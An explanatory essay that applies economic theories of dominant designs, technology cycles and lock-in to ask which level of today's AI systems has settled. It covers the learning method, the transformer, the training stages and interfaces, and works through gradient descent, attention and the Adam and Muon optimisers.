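# Which Level of an AI System Would Lock In: Dominant Designs in Nested Hierarchies

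## Dominant designs and the levels of an AI system

A dominant design is the set of choices for a product's core parts that most producers in a class have adopted. The term comes from research on manufacturing, where scholars noticed that young industries tend to try many versions of a product and then converge on one. Early cars ran on steam, electricity or petrol. Within a few years, most carmakers had adopted the internal combustion engine and competed over other things.

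Something similar may have happened in artificial intelligence. Developers build the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT in very similar ways. If AI has settled on a design, that design could be the general idea of training a neural network on data, one particular kind of network, a certain order of training steps, or only the way other software connects to a model. Which of these it is affects how much we can predict about later systems. For example, a motorist in 1910 who knew that cars would go on burning petrol still could not have predicted how many cylinders they would have.

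### What counts as a dominant design

William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the concept of a dominant design in 1978 from a study of the car industry. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) reports that they saw it as the turning point between made-to-order products and standardised mass production. In their account, a producer brings out a model with broader appeal than its predecessors, usually by combining innovations that had appeared separately in earlier products. The model then takes a significant share of the market, and competitors have to imitate it or leave. Later scholars have kept the claims that producers adopt the design widely and that the nature of competition changes around the time it appears, but they disagree on whether the design causes that change or results from it.

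The change in competition made the idea useful to business schools. Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, describes a "fluid" phase, in which products change quickly and neither makers nor buyers know which features will matter, and a "specific" phase, in which firms sell much the same thing and compete on price. The dominant design marks the start of the specific phase. Utterback's examples include the sealed refrigeration unit and the standardised diesel locomotive. Products can still improve a lot after that point. Technology Review's *The Evolution of Innovation* (2010), which reprints parts of the 1978 article, says that the Douglas DC-3 airliner of 1936 held off major innovation in commercial aircraft until the jets of the 1950s. Manufacturers only stretched and refined it, yet airlines' operating cost per passenger-mile fell by another 50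 percent.

In 1990, Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman proposed a numerical threshold for the vague term "widely adopted". Under their definition, as quoted by Murmann and Frenken, a dominant design is a single configuration, or a narrow range of them, that accounts for over 50% of new product sales or new process installations and keeps a 50% share for at least four years. Anderson and Tushman added that observers can recognise such a design only in retrospect.

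The threshold's four-year requirement is a constraint in AI, because the mass market in chatbots began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and is only about four years old in December 2026. It is also unclear what to count as a sale, since one could count models released, paying customers or the volume of text that models produce, and the shares would differ. The phrase "new process installations" is helpful, however, because it allows a production method to be a dominant design as well as a product, and several of the choices at issue in AI concern how developers train a model.

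It is also unclear whether the theory applies to AI. Researchers developed it by studying technologies such as cars, typewriters and glass-making machines, and Murmann and Frenken found no agreement on which technologies it covers. Some scholars restrict it to complex assembled products or to mass markets with fairly uniform tastes, while Anderson and Tushman apply it to any technology free from patent interference. AI systems do have many interdependent parts that developers can combine in different ways, the feature most versions of the theory rely on.

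### Technology cycles

Abernathy and Utterback thought a dominant design emerged once in the life of a product. Others see a repeating pattern, called the technology cycle. A breakthrough opens a period of variation, in which firms try rival designs. Selection follows, as one design wins most of the market. Firms then refine that design through a long period of incremental change, until another breakthrough restarts the cycle.

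The best-known evidence for the repeating version comes from Anderson and Tushman's historical study of three industries. They followed cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982, and found that a single standard generally followed each breakthrough where patents were not a significant factor. The breakthrough never became the dominant design in its original form, and the winning design lagged behind the technical frontier of its day. Most of the technical progress they observed came in the unsettled periods before a standard emerged. Three industries are a small sample, but the findings give reason not to assume that a dominant design must be the most advanced one available, or that rapid progress is a sign that an industry has already settled.

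### Lock-in

Lock-in means that a choice persists because switching is costly, even if an alternative would be as good or better. Producers may also share a design without being locked in, because it is the best one they know of.

The standard account of how this can come about is economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. Suppose technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives its first adopter 4. Every ten adoptions of A raise its payoff by 1, and every ten adoptions of B raise its payoff by 3. The first adopter picks A, which makes A slightly more attractive to the second, and so on. After ninety adoptions, the next person would get 19 from A and still only 4 from B, because nobody has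 adopted B. Had the first ninety all chosen B, the next person would get 31 from it. Each adopter chose the technology with the higher payoff at the time, but together they ended up with the one whose payoff is lower after ninety adoptions.

Real cases of lock-in usually involve parts that have to fit one another. Puffert's example in *Path Dependence* is railway gauge, the width between the rails. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and over half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. None of the original track or rolling stock is still in service, but the gauge has survived because track and wheels wear out at different times and each replacement has to fit whatever remains. A railway that changed its gauge alone would also lose its connection to neighbouring railways.

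Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, question whether markets get stuck with inferior technology in this way. They argue that Arthur's result depends on what the adopters know. If people can see that B will eventually yield higher returns, whoever owns B has a reason to subsidise early adopters and recover the money later. They also re-examine a favourite example of lock-in, the victory of VHS over Sony's supposedly superior Betamax. The two formats were technically close, but the VHS cassette was larger and held more tape, and buyers wanted to record whole films. By this account, VHS won because it suited its customers better. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor when a technique is new, which is when adopters choose. That reply seems right for a field as unsettled as AI, though the VHS case still shows how easily people can mistake the success of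 a better-suited product for lock-in.

### Products as systems within systems

This leaves open which part of a product the term "dominant design" refers to. Murmann and Frenken show how much the answer matters. Abernathy dated the victory of the internal combustion engine to 1902 and that of one version of it, the V-8, to the 1930s. Both are claims about dominant designs in cars, but at different levels of detail.

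The idea that complex things come in levels owes most to Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) defines a hierarchy as a system of interrelated subsystems, each of which has subsystems of its own, down to some lowest level of elementary parts. For example, cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs, and a book divides into chapters, sections and sentences. Simon explains the advantage of this structure with a story about two watchmakers whose watches each have a thousand parts. One assembles each watch in a single run, and the unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever the telephone interrupts the work. The other builds stable units of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit being assembled. If there is a 1% chance of interruption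 as each part is added, Simon calculates that the first watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch.

Murmann and Frenken apply the same scheme to aircraft. An aircraft consists of a fuselage, wings, a means of propulsion and landing gear. A wing contains flaps, fuel tanks and lights, and a flap has a lattice and a skin held together by rivets. Each level can go through its own technology cycle. Engineers can therefore try new flaps without changing the rest of the wing, and an industry can have a dominant design at a higher level without having one at a lower level.

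The history of aircraft supports this. Every aeroplane uses a fixed wing for lift and a separate source of thrust, a principle George Cayley proposed in 1809. But a study included in Murmann and Frenken's review compared aircraft by features such as the type and number of engines, and found a dominant design only between 1933 and 1942. Variety increased after that. In 1960, someone could have argued that aircraft had a dominant design because they shared Cayley's principle, or that they had none because these features varied.

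A lower-level part can also settle an industry's direction. Tushman and Murmann's *Dominant Designs, Technology Cycles, and Organizational Outcomes* gives the example of watches, in which quartz movements displaced the tuning fork and the mechanical escapement. The movement is only one component of a watch, but nearly everything a watch does depends on it. Murmann and Frenken call the number of functions that change when a component changes its pleiotropy, and use it to separate core parts from peripheral ones.

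### How developers make a language model

The base of a language model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple function to the next layer. Large models have many billions of weights. The network's final output is a probability for every token that might come next.

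Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and developers improve them by gradient descent, a method of training that repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that reduces its error. For a language model the usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 20% means an error of about 1.61, and a probability of 50% an error of about 0.69. Calculus supplies a slope for each weight, meaning the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased a little. The training program then moves every weight a small step against its slope:

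new weight = old weight − step size × slope

It repeats this very many times on fresh text. The procedure is not specific to language, and it works on networks with many different internal arrangements.

The arrangement most people associate with language models is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. It stacks two kinds of layer. Attention layers let the model, at each position in a text, draw directly on other positions. The layer computes a relevance score for each of those positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information held there. In the sentence "Maria put the kettle on the stove and it began to whistle", an attention layer can carry information from "kettle" to the position of "it". Feed-forward layers pass the numbers at each position separately through the same small network.

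Models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text written by people. This gives it broad knowledge but leaves it awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers or on ratings of its own answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Both stages normally change the weights by gradient descent.

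A trained model only turns tokens into probabilities. Other software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Companies build the rest of the product around that loop, with programs that supply standing instructions, fetch documents, run code the model has written and feed back the results. These pieces connect through interfaces, which are fixed rules for how parts connect that let each side change independently. One example is the format in which an outside program sends a request to a model and receives the reply. Utterback observes that one firm's product is often another firm's equipment or material. A model is likewise the finished product of the company that trained it and a component for the thousands of companies that build on it.

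### The candidate levels

There are four places in this structure where the industry might have fixed a choice.

| Level | What would be fixed | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | Neural networks trained by gradient descent | The arrangement of layers, the data, the order of training |
| Network architecture | The transformer, with its attention and feed-forward layers | The size and details of the layers, the training methods |
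| Training sequence | Pretraining followed by post-training | The kind of network, the techniques within each stage |
| Interfaces | The rules by which models connect to other software | The model itself, and how its developer trained it |

These levels do not nest as neatly as flaps within wings, because the transformer is part of the finished model, gradient descent and the training sequence are part of the process of making it, and the interfaces lie mostly outside it. More than one level could be fixed at once. It may also be that none is, and that today's systems resemble one another because developers copy whatever currently works best and would readily drop it for something better.

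Widespread use alone does not show lock-in. If nine in ten new models share a feature, developers might be able to replace it next year at little expense, or replacing it might be too expensive. Evidence of lock-in would have to cover the cost of switching and what developers did when they had an alternative at least as good.

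## How the theory tells core parts from peripheral ones

A dominant design is a set of choices for a product's core parts, so the theory needs a rule for deciding which parts are core. Murmann and Frenken judge how core a part is by how many of the product's functions change when it changes. The rule cannot depend on how often parts change, because if "core" meant whatever had stayed the same, almost every industry would have a dominant design by definition, and the theory would predict nothing. Murmann and Frenken's rule draws on two decades of research into how design decisions depend on one another.

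### Decisions that set the terms for others

Some design decisions determine which problems engineers work on next. Clark (1985), in *The interaction of design hierarchies and market concepts in technological evolution*, illustrates this with the car engine. The central decision was which fuel to use and how to turn it into motion. Once carmakers had chosen petrol and internal combustion, they had to work out how to start the engine, arrange the cylinders and position the valves. An industry that had chosen electric cars would have worked on battery chemistry instead. Clark calls a choice like the petrol engine a core concept, and the resulting list of problems a technical agenda.

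Technical factors only partly explain the order in which carmakers worked through their agenda. Clark's data on American cars from 1895 to 1940 show far more innovation in engines than in transmissions until the late 1920s, and the reverse in the 1930s. The principles behind the semi-automatic transmissions of the 1930s were available by 1920 at the latest, so engineers had not been waiting for a scientific discovery. Clark argues that early buyers wanted cheap, rugged transport, which Ford's Model T gave them. By the 1920s, cars had closed steel bodies and more of their drivers lived in cities and disliked changing gear, so convenience mattered more. A purely technical account of core parts would leave out the influence of what buyers wanted.

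Clark also explains how a core choice becomes harder to reverse as work continues on problems lower down the hierarchy. That work makes the choice more attractive because it improves the product that rests on it. Better starters and valves, for example, improved petrol cars but not steam cars. Reversing the choice would also make much of that work worthless, along with the skills and equipment that went into it. This is one way the increasing returns in Arthur's model can arise.

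### Components and the links between them

A product also depends on how its components fit together. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) uses the example of a company that makes large electric ceiling fans. Improving the blade would be an incremental innovation. Moving to central air conditioning would be a radical one, since it needs new components, such as compressors, and new links between them. A portable fan would be an architectural innovation, in which the links change while the ideas behind the components stay the same. It has much the same blade, motor and controls as the ceiling fan, but the motor now sits in the room next to the blade, and the smaller size means that the weight of the housing affects how well the blade performs. In modular innovation, the idea behind a component changes while the links stay the same, as when digital dialling replaced analogue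 dialling in telephones.

Architectural innovation can seriously hurt companies that know the components well. In the mid-1970s, Xerox's competitors offered copiers that were smaller and more reliable than its own but needed little new science. Xerox had invented the core technologies, yet it took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time. Henderson and Clark argue that once an industry has a dominant design, firms stop learning about other ways to combine the parts. Their knowledge of the existing arrangement becomes part of their routines, which makes it hard to notice and correct.

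For this reason Henderson and Clark include the links in their definition of a dominant design. The dominant design for the car covered the petrol engine, the transmission and drive train that connected it to the wheels, and the decision to mount the engine on a frame instead of on the axles.

Henderson and Clark's terms can cause confusion in AI, where "architecture" usually means the arrangement of layers inside a neural network. Suppose a developer replaces a model's attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of storing every position. If the new layers have the same input and output formats as the old ones, AI researchers would call this a new architecture, while Henderson and Clark would call it a modular innovation.

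Michael Tushman and Lori Rosenkopf argued in 1992 that the path of a technology is a social outcome as well as a technical one. In Dokko, Nigam and Rosenkopf's (2012) summary of the argument, organisations and individuals compete to shape a technology while it is unsettled, and interact much less once change becomes incremental. Tushman and Murmann introduced the idea that each level of a product can go through its own technology cycle. Applying that idea requires a consistent way to identify the core parts at each level.

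### Operational principles and design spaces

To decide which products to compare, Murmann and Frenken first group them by operational principle, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for how a product's parts work together to achieve its purpose. A balloon and an aeroplane both carry people through the air, but a balloon floats because it is lighter than the air it displaces, whereas an aeroplane gets its lift by moving a wing through the air. They therefore belong to different classes, and a new kind of balloon would not be evidence against a dominant design in aeroplanes.

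The choice of class can decide the answer in advance. If we define the class as neural networks trained by gradient descent, every member uses gradient descent by definition, so we can't learn from that whether developers have settled on it. To find out, we need a broader class, such as all software that answers questions in ordinary language, which would also include programs that follow rules written by linguists. The original class is broad enough for a question about the transformer, because it contains many networks that are not transformers.

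The next step is to describe the design space, the set of all possible designs in the class. Each dimension of the space is a feature that can vary, and each feature has a number of options. Multiplying the numbers of options gives the number of designs, so a product with three features that have two, three and four options has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

These numbers grow quickly. Murmann and Frenken work through the case of a glider with nine dimensions, which give 12,960,000 possible designs. If designers fix the first four dimensions, only 6,000 designs remain:

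12,960,000 ÷ 2,160 = 6,000

Here 2,160 is the number of ways to combine the options in the first four dimensions. Someone who tested one design a day would need about 35,000 years to try all the gliders, but only about sixteen to try the remaining 6,000. A dominant design therefore makes it much easier to search for improvements, but the best of the 6,000 may be worse than a glider that the first four choices ruled out.

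Fixing any four dimensions would shrink the design space, even four that hardly affect how the glider flies, so we can't predict from the arithmetic alone which dimensions designers will fix.

### Counting the functions a part affects

Murmann and Frenken borrowed the term pleiotropy from biology, where it means that one gene affects several traits. A different engine can alter a car's speed, range, noise, fuel consumption and handling, whereas different seat covers alter its comfort and appearance. The engine therefore has high pleiotropy and is a core component, while the seat covers are peripheral.

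Murmann and Frenken's definition of a dominant design covers only the core components, which helps specify what Anderson and Tushman's definition means by a "single configuration". Two cars can share a dominant design even if their seat covers differ. An interface, such as railway gauge, can also be a core component.

A part can be essential to a product and still have low pleiotropy. A blown fuse can stop a car, but engineers can switch to another kind of fuse without affecting much else. The test of pleiotropy is to replace the part with a different version, because removing it may show only that the product needed something there.

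Pleiotropy helps to explain why core components tend to stay the same. Suppose that each time an engineer changes a part, every function it affects has a 0.7 chance of escaping harm, independently of the others. The chance that the change harms nothing is then 0.7 multiplied by itself once for each function:

| Functions the part affects | Chance that a change harms none of them | Average number of attempts needed |
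|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04 | 25 |

The 0.7 is an invented figure, and the requirement that nothing gets worse is stricter than Murmann and Frenken's criterion. They consider the net effect on performance, so a change can succeed if its benefits outweigh its harms. Early jet engines burned far more fuel than piston engines, but airlines bought them because jet aircraft flew faster. The calculation also assumes that harm to one function is independent of harm to the others. If a single flaw would damage all nine functions or none, the chance of avoiding harm is 0.7 however many functions there are.

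Even so, the general point seems right. A change to a core part can go wrong in more ways, and engineers have to test it against more of the product, so they will usually want a larger expected gain before attempting it. This is a reason to expect lock-in at core parts, but it does not establish lock-in in any particular case.

Designers can also reduce a part's pleiotropy by agreeing on an interface, because a new version that fits the interface should disturb fewer functions. So whether a part is core can change over a product's history.

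### How one level can settle before another

The design at a higher level can settle while designs at the level below still vary. For example, aircraft can share Cayley's principle but have different engines. Murmann and Frenken argue that once a product's core is stable, innovation tends to shift to the peripheral parts at the same level and to the parts inside them. One reason is that people who work on a component then know what it has to fit.

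The evidence includes counts of firms. In many industries, the number of producers rises while several designs compete and falls after one becomes dominant. The number of American carmakers peaked in 1909, and the number of tyre makers in 1922. The thirteen-year gap is consistent with the design of cars settling before the design of tyres, but it is weak evidence. Tyre makers also sell replacements to people who already own cars, so their market could have kept growing after carmakers began to fail, whatever was happening to tyre design.

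The second case is the System/360, a family of computers that IBM announced in 1964. Its parts connected in standard ways, so other companies could sell disk drives and other equipment that plugged into IBM's machines. The number of listed companies making computer subsystems rose from 95 in 1970 to 244 in 1980. This fits the claim that fixed rules for the whole system encourage activity in its parts. But demand for computers was growing quickly in any case, and there is no similar industry without standard connections to compare it with. The count also does not measure how much the companies' designs differed. Both cases are consistent with the theory, but growing markets could explain them more simply.

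Change at a lower level can also reopen a choice at a higher one. Funk gives an example from computer chips in *The Sources and Timing of Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*. Chipmakers had favoured bipolar transistors, which were fast but produced a lot of heat. Many small improvements in manufacturing equipment then let them fit more transistors on each chip, which made heat a bigger problem. In the 1970s and 1980s, the advantages of cooler types of transistor came to outweigh the speed of bipolar ones.

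Something similar happened in sound recording. According to Funk's *Technological Change within Hierarchies*, many firms, including Thomas Edison's, kept making cylinders because a disc player needed a more sophisticated motor to adjust the disc's speed as the needle moved inward. Motors then improved, and manufacturers learned to fit more sound on each disc, until a listener could store fifty discs in the space of four ordinary cylinders. Edison did not introduce a disc player until 1913, and it could not play most existing records because their grooves were cut differently. Funk warns against generalising from these industries because they were not chosen at random. Still, they show that a period in which the core stays stable while the parts around it improve can precede a change in the core.

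Customers can have the same effect. Clark reports that chipmakers knew in the 1950s how to add impurities to silicon by ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into it. They kept using diffusion, an older method that exposes the silicon to a vapour, because it was accurate enough for their products. In the late 1960s, new products such as pocket calculators created demand for small, low-power chips, and engineers returned to ion implantation. An alternative can therefore go largely unused for more than ten years and still be at least as good as the established method for some purposes.

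### Parts and descriptions

"Level" can mean a position in a hierarchy of parts and wholes, like the one Simon described. A piston is part of an engine, and an engine is part of a car. "Level" can also mean granularity, which is how finely we describe designs and so which of them count as the same. "V-8" and "petrol engine" both describe a whole engine, but "V-8" is more specific.

Whether an industry has a dominant design can depend on how finely we classify its products. Suppose ten carmakers have equal sales and all use petrol engines, but four use four cylinders, three use six and three use eight. If we classify the cars by type of engine, one design has 100% of the market, but if we classify them by number of cylinders, the most popular design has 40%, which is below Anderson and Tushman's threshold of 50%. Similarly, the 6,000 gliders that remain after designers fix four dimensions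 could count as one design or as 6,000.

The right granularity depends on the question. Someone who runs a petrol station needs to know whether cars will keep using petrol, while a supplier of crankshafts also needs to know the number of cylinders. The main danger is choosing a granularity after seeing the data, because researchers can then describe products loosely enough to find stability or strictly enough to find change.

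This problem is acute for the transformer. The attention layers in two transformers can differ in many details, so a strict enough description would put nearly every new model in its own class. A loose enough description, such as "a neural network that processes text in order", would include the transformer's rivals. Descriptions between these extremes can still disagree about hybrid models, which mix recurrent layers with some attention layers. The transformer's share is larger if any model with attention counts as a transformer than if every block of layers must include attention.

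### Why the choices in AI do not form one ladder

The main choices in AI are different kinds of thing, so they do not form a single hierarchy from general to specific. A neural network is a kind of artefact, and a transformer is a narrower kind of neural network. Gradient descent is a method for adjusting a neural network, and pretraining followed by post-training is a production process.

A simple test is to ask of each choice, "Can this change while the others stay?"

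- **The transformer** can change. A developer can train a recurrent network by gradient descent, with pretraining followed by post-training.
- **Gradient descent** can change too. A developer could keep the transformer and search for good weights by making random changes and keeping the ones that help.
- **The training sequence** can also change. A developer could skip pretraining and train a transformer from the start by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, still using gradient descent.
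- **Neural networks** cannot change while the transformer stays, because every transformer is a neural network. Gradient descent could stay, since it can also fit simpler models, such as a straight line through points on a graph.

Only one pair of choices, the neural network and the transformer, is therefore strictly ordered. The two differ in granularity, since a transformer is a kind of neural network, as a V-8 is a kind of engine. To find a part-whole relation, we have to look inside the transformer, at its attention and feed-forward layers.

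The answers above concern what is possible. Lock-in depends on whether a developer could change one choice without making the system much worse or more expensive. Training a large model by random changes might take far too much computing power to be practical. The choices may also support each other. If a network became popular because it trains well by gradient descent, a developer who gave up gradient descent would have less reason to keep that network. The links that Henderson and Clark describe can exist between a product and the method of making it, as well as between two components.

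Clark's work helps to classify the training sequence as core or peripheral, even though it is not a component of the finished model. He separates production changes that make the same product faster or more cheaply from those that alter the product. The advances in casting and machining behind the 1932 Ford's V-8 engine altered the product, because they allowed Ford to offer much better performance for the engine's weight and cost. Some changes to AI training, such as spreading the same calculations over more chips, only make the same model faster or more cheaply. Replacing pretraining would alter the product, because it would change the information the model contains. We can therefore count the functions that a training choice affects, as we would for a physical part.

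### An illustrative map of an AI system

The table below applies the method to six components of a language model, including training choices and one interface. A "yes" means that a different version of the component would probably change that function noticeably. The entries are judgements based on how the components work, meant only to illustrate the method. Developers can measure some of these effects by replacing a component and retesting the model.

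| Component | Training efficiency | Training stability | Running cost | Long-text recall | Following instructions | Working with other software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – | 4 |
| Attention layers | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 4 |
| Feed-forward layers | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | 3 |
| Tokeniser | yes | – | yes | yes | – | – | 3 |
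| Post-training examples and rewards | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | 2 |
| Format for requests from other programs | – | – | – | – | – | yes | 1 |

Training efficiency is how much the model learns from a given amount of computation. Training is stable if the error falls fairly smoothly, without sudden spikes. Long-text recall is the model's ability to use a detail from much earlier in a text.

Attention layers affect running cost because they compare each position in a text with many others, so the work grows as the text gets longer. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, affects cost because longer tokens leave the model with fewer to process. Longer tokens also let more text fit within a fixed number of tokens, which can help recall. Gradient descent has no mark for running cost because a network of a given size takes the same computing to run however its developer found the weights.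 Post-training has a mark because rewards can teach a model to write longer or shorter answers.

On this map, gradient descent and attention are the most central components and the request format is the most peripheral. At the earlier figure of 0.7 per function, a change to the attention layers would have about a 24% chance of harming nothing, compared with 70% for a change to the request format. But the format's total is low partly because the map covers only the model and leaves out the many products that would stop working if the format changed.

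The totals also depend on which functions we list. Training efficiency and training stability could reasonably count as one function, "ease of training". Attention and gradient descent would then each affect three functions instead of four. The tokeniser would still affect three, so it would rise from a tie for third place to a tie for first, although the system had not changed. Functions can also overlap. A model that cannot recall an instruction from earlier in a long text cannot follow it, which is an argument for giving attention another mark.

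How finely we divide the components matters just as much. Attention layers include a rule for scoring how relevant each position is, a way of representing word order and a store of information about earlier text. If we listed these separately, each might affect only one or two functions, and attention would no longer be at the top of the table. If we instead combined all the layers into one component called "the network", that component would affect at least four.

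A yes-or-no mark also doesn't show how large an effect is. Someone could record the size instead, but they would then have to weigh a loss of recall against a rise in cost, and users would weigh these differently. A company that summarises long contracts, for example, cares more about recall than one that sorts short emails.

Murmann and Frenken's method therefore cannot give one objective ranking of components. An analyst can learn more by drawing up several reasonable lists of functions and components before looking at which parts have survived, then checking which parts rank highly on most of the lists. In both versions above, gradient descent and attention rank first or tie for first, but the tokeniser does so only when the two training functions count as one.

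## The case for neural networks trained by gradient descent

The learning method is the broadest choice the industry may have fixed. If it is fixed, later AI systems will still be neural networks trained by gradient descent, whatever else changes.

The simplest argument for neural networks trained by gradient descent is their record since about 2010, when Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were still trying to revive interest in them. LeCun recounts in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that almost every speech recogniser on mobile phones used a neural network within eighteen months of the first successful papers. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across a whole image, took over image recognition from 2013. Transformers later displaced recurrent networks in language. These networks have very different layers, but developers trained all of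 them by gradient descent.

### An early forecast and a later critic

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put forward an early version of this view in 2016. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that could replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. One reason to take the possibility seriously was that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well over the previous thirty years compared with methods that required an understanding of how to think. Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was more than 10%, and he thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to train it.

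A forecast in 2016 that language systems would remain recurrent would have failed after the transformer appeared in 2017, whereas Christiano's forecast did not depend on the kind of network. But Christiano was asking whether existing ideas would be enough to build very capable AI. They could be enough even if developers later found something better, so his argument supports a forecast of continuity more than a claim of lock-in.

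LeCun's views are useful evidence because he rejects so much of current practice. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) advises researchers to abandon generative models, probabilistic models and most reinforcement learning, and tells anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. Brown University (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to pursue an alternative.

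That alternative is still a trained neural network. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to write down a useful probability for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids the problem by predicting a summary of the next frame. One network, the encoder, turns a frame into a list of numbers that leaves out unpredictable detail. A second network predicts the next frame's list. Developers train the two together and have to stop the encoder from producing the same list for every frame, because prediction would then be trivial.

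LeCun's slides add that a world model, a system that predicts the results of actions, should be "preferably differentiable", meaning that calculus can find how its output responds to small changes. His stricter 2022 plan had six modules and assumed that all of them were differentiable, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. So a prominent critic of language models would keep the learning method and replace almost everything below it. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, since LeCun has spent a career on neural networks and assumes gradient-based learning instead of arguing for it.

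### Why gradient descent affects so much of a system

Gradient descent needs a slope for every weight, and developers get these slopes by backpropagation, which works from the error back towards the input. Imagine a network with only two weights. It multiplies an input of 2 by a first weight of 3, giving 6, and multiplies that by a second weight of 0.5, giving an output of 3. The right answer is 5. If the error is the square of the difference, it is 4. The backward pass then goes as follows:

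- The slope of the error at the output is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4.
- The second weight multiplied a value of 6, so its slope is −4 × 6 = −24.
- Passing back through the second weight gives −4 × 0.5 = −2. The first weight multiplied a value of 2, so its slope is −2 × 2 = −4.

With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 3.04 and 0.74. The output rises to about 4.5 and the error falls to about 0.25.

In a backward pass, each stage reuses the result of the one after it, so the pass takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards, however many weights there are. Finding the slopes for a billion weights by nudging each one in turn and rerunning the network would take a billion extra runs.

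The drawback of gradient descent is that every step between a weight and the error has to be differentiable. Consider a program that answers "yes" whenever a score exceeds 0.5. Raising the score from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the answer unchanged, so the slope is zero and training has no basis for raising the score further. Network designers therefore prefer blends to hard choices. An attention layer takes a weighted average over many positions, where an ordinary program might look up just one. Many large models still include a hard choice, sending each token to only a few of their many feed-forward networks, called experts. Designers usually multiply each chosen expert's output by the score that selected it, so that gradient descent can train the part of the model that computes the scores.

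The learning method also shapes the software and hardware around a model. Programming tools such as PyTorch calculate slopes automatically for any network made of differentiable parts. The optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes in the weights, stores numbers of its own. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, note that these numbers typically take up much more memory than the weights, and so influence how engineers divide a model among chips. The chips are especially fast at the matrix multiplication that networks need. This work on software and hardware makes gradient descent more attractive to the next developer, just as better starters and valves made petrol cars more attractive.

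### From Adam to Muon

If the learning method is fixed, there should be room for change beneath it, and optimisers have changed a good deal since 2024. The long-standing favourites are Adam and its close variant AdamW. At each step, Adam:

1. computes the slope for every weight;
2. updates two running averages for each weight, one of its slopes and one of its squared slopes;
3. divides the average slope by the square root of the average squared slope;
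4. moves the weight against the result, multiplied by the step size.

After the division, steady slopes of 10 and 0.001 both become 1, so their weights move equally far. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a grid, or matrix. It:

1. computes the slope for every weight, as Adam does;
2. keeps one running average of the slopes;
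3. adjusts the whole matrix of averages so that its separate patterns of change have equal strength, an operation called orthogonalisation;
4. moves the weights against the result, multiplied by the step size.

Four weights are enough to show the difference, if their slopes stay the same from step to step:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 5, 4 | 4, 5 |
| Direction from Adam | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
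| Direction from Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The slopes combine two patterns. In the strong one, all four weights move together. In the weak one, the top-left and bottom-right weights move one way and the other two move the opposite way. Their strengths are 9 and 1 in the units Muon uses. Adam's result contains only the strong pattern, while Muon gives both a strength of 1. According to PyTorch, a few strong patterns tend to dominate the slopes in transformers, so evening out the strengths amplifies rare but important patterns. Finding the patterns exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with several rounds of matrix multiplication.

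Several of the largest open-weight models use Muon or a variant of it. PyTorch lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, gives faster convergence and more stable training as the reasons for using Muon. DeepSeek kept AdamW for some parts, including the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two further changes. DeepSeek applied Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and replaced Adam for the embeddings with another rule. These are all Chinese models with published methods, and developers of closed models rarely disclose their optimisers, so Muon's share across the industry is unknown.

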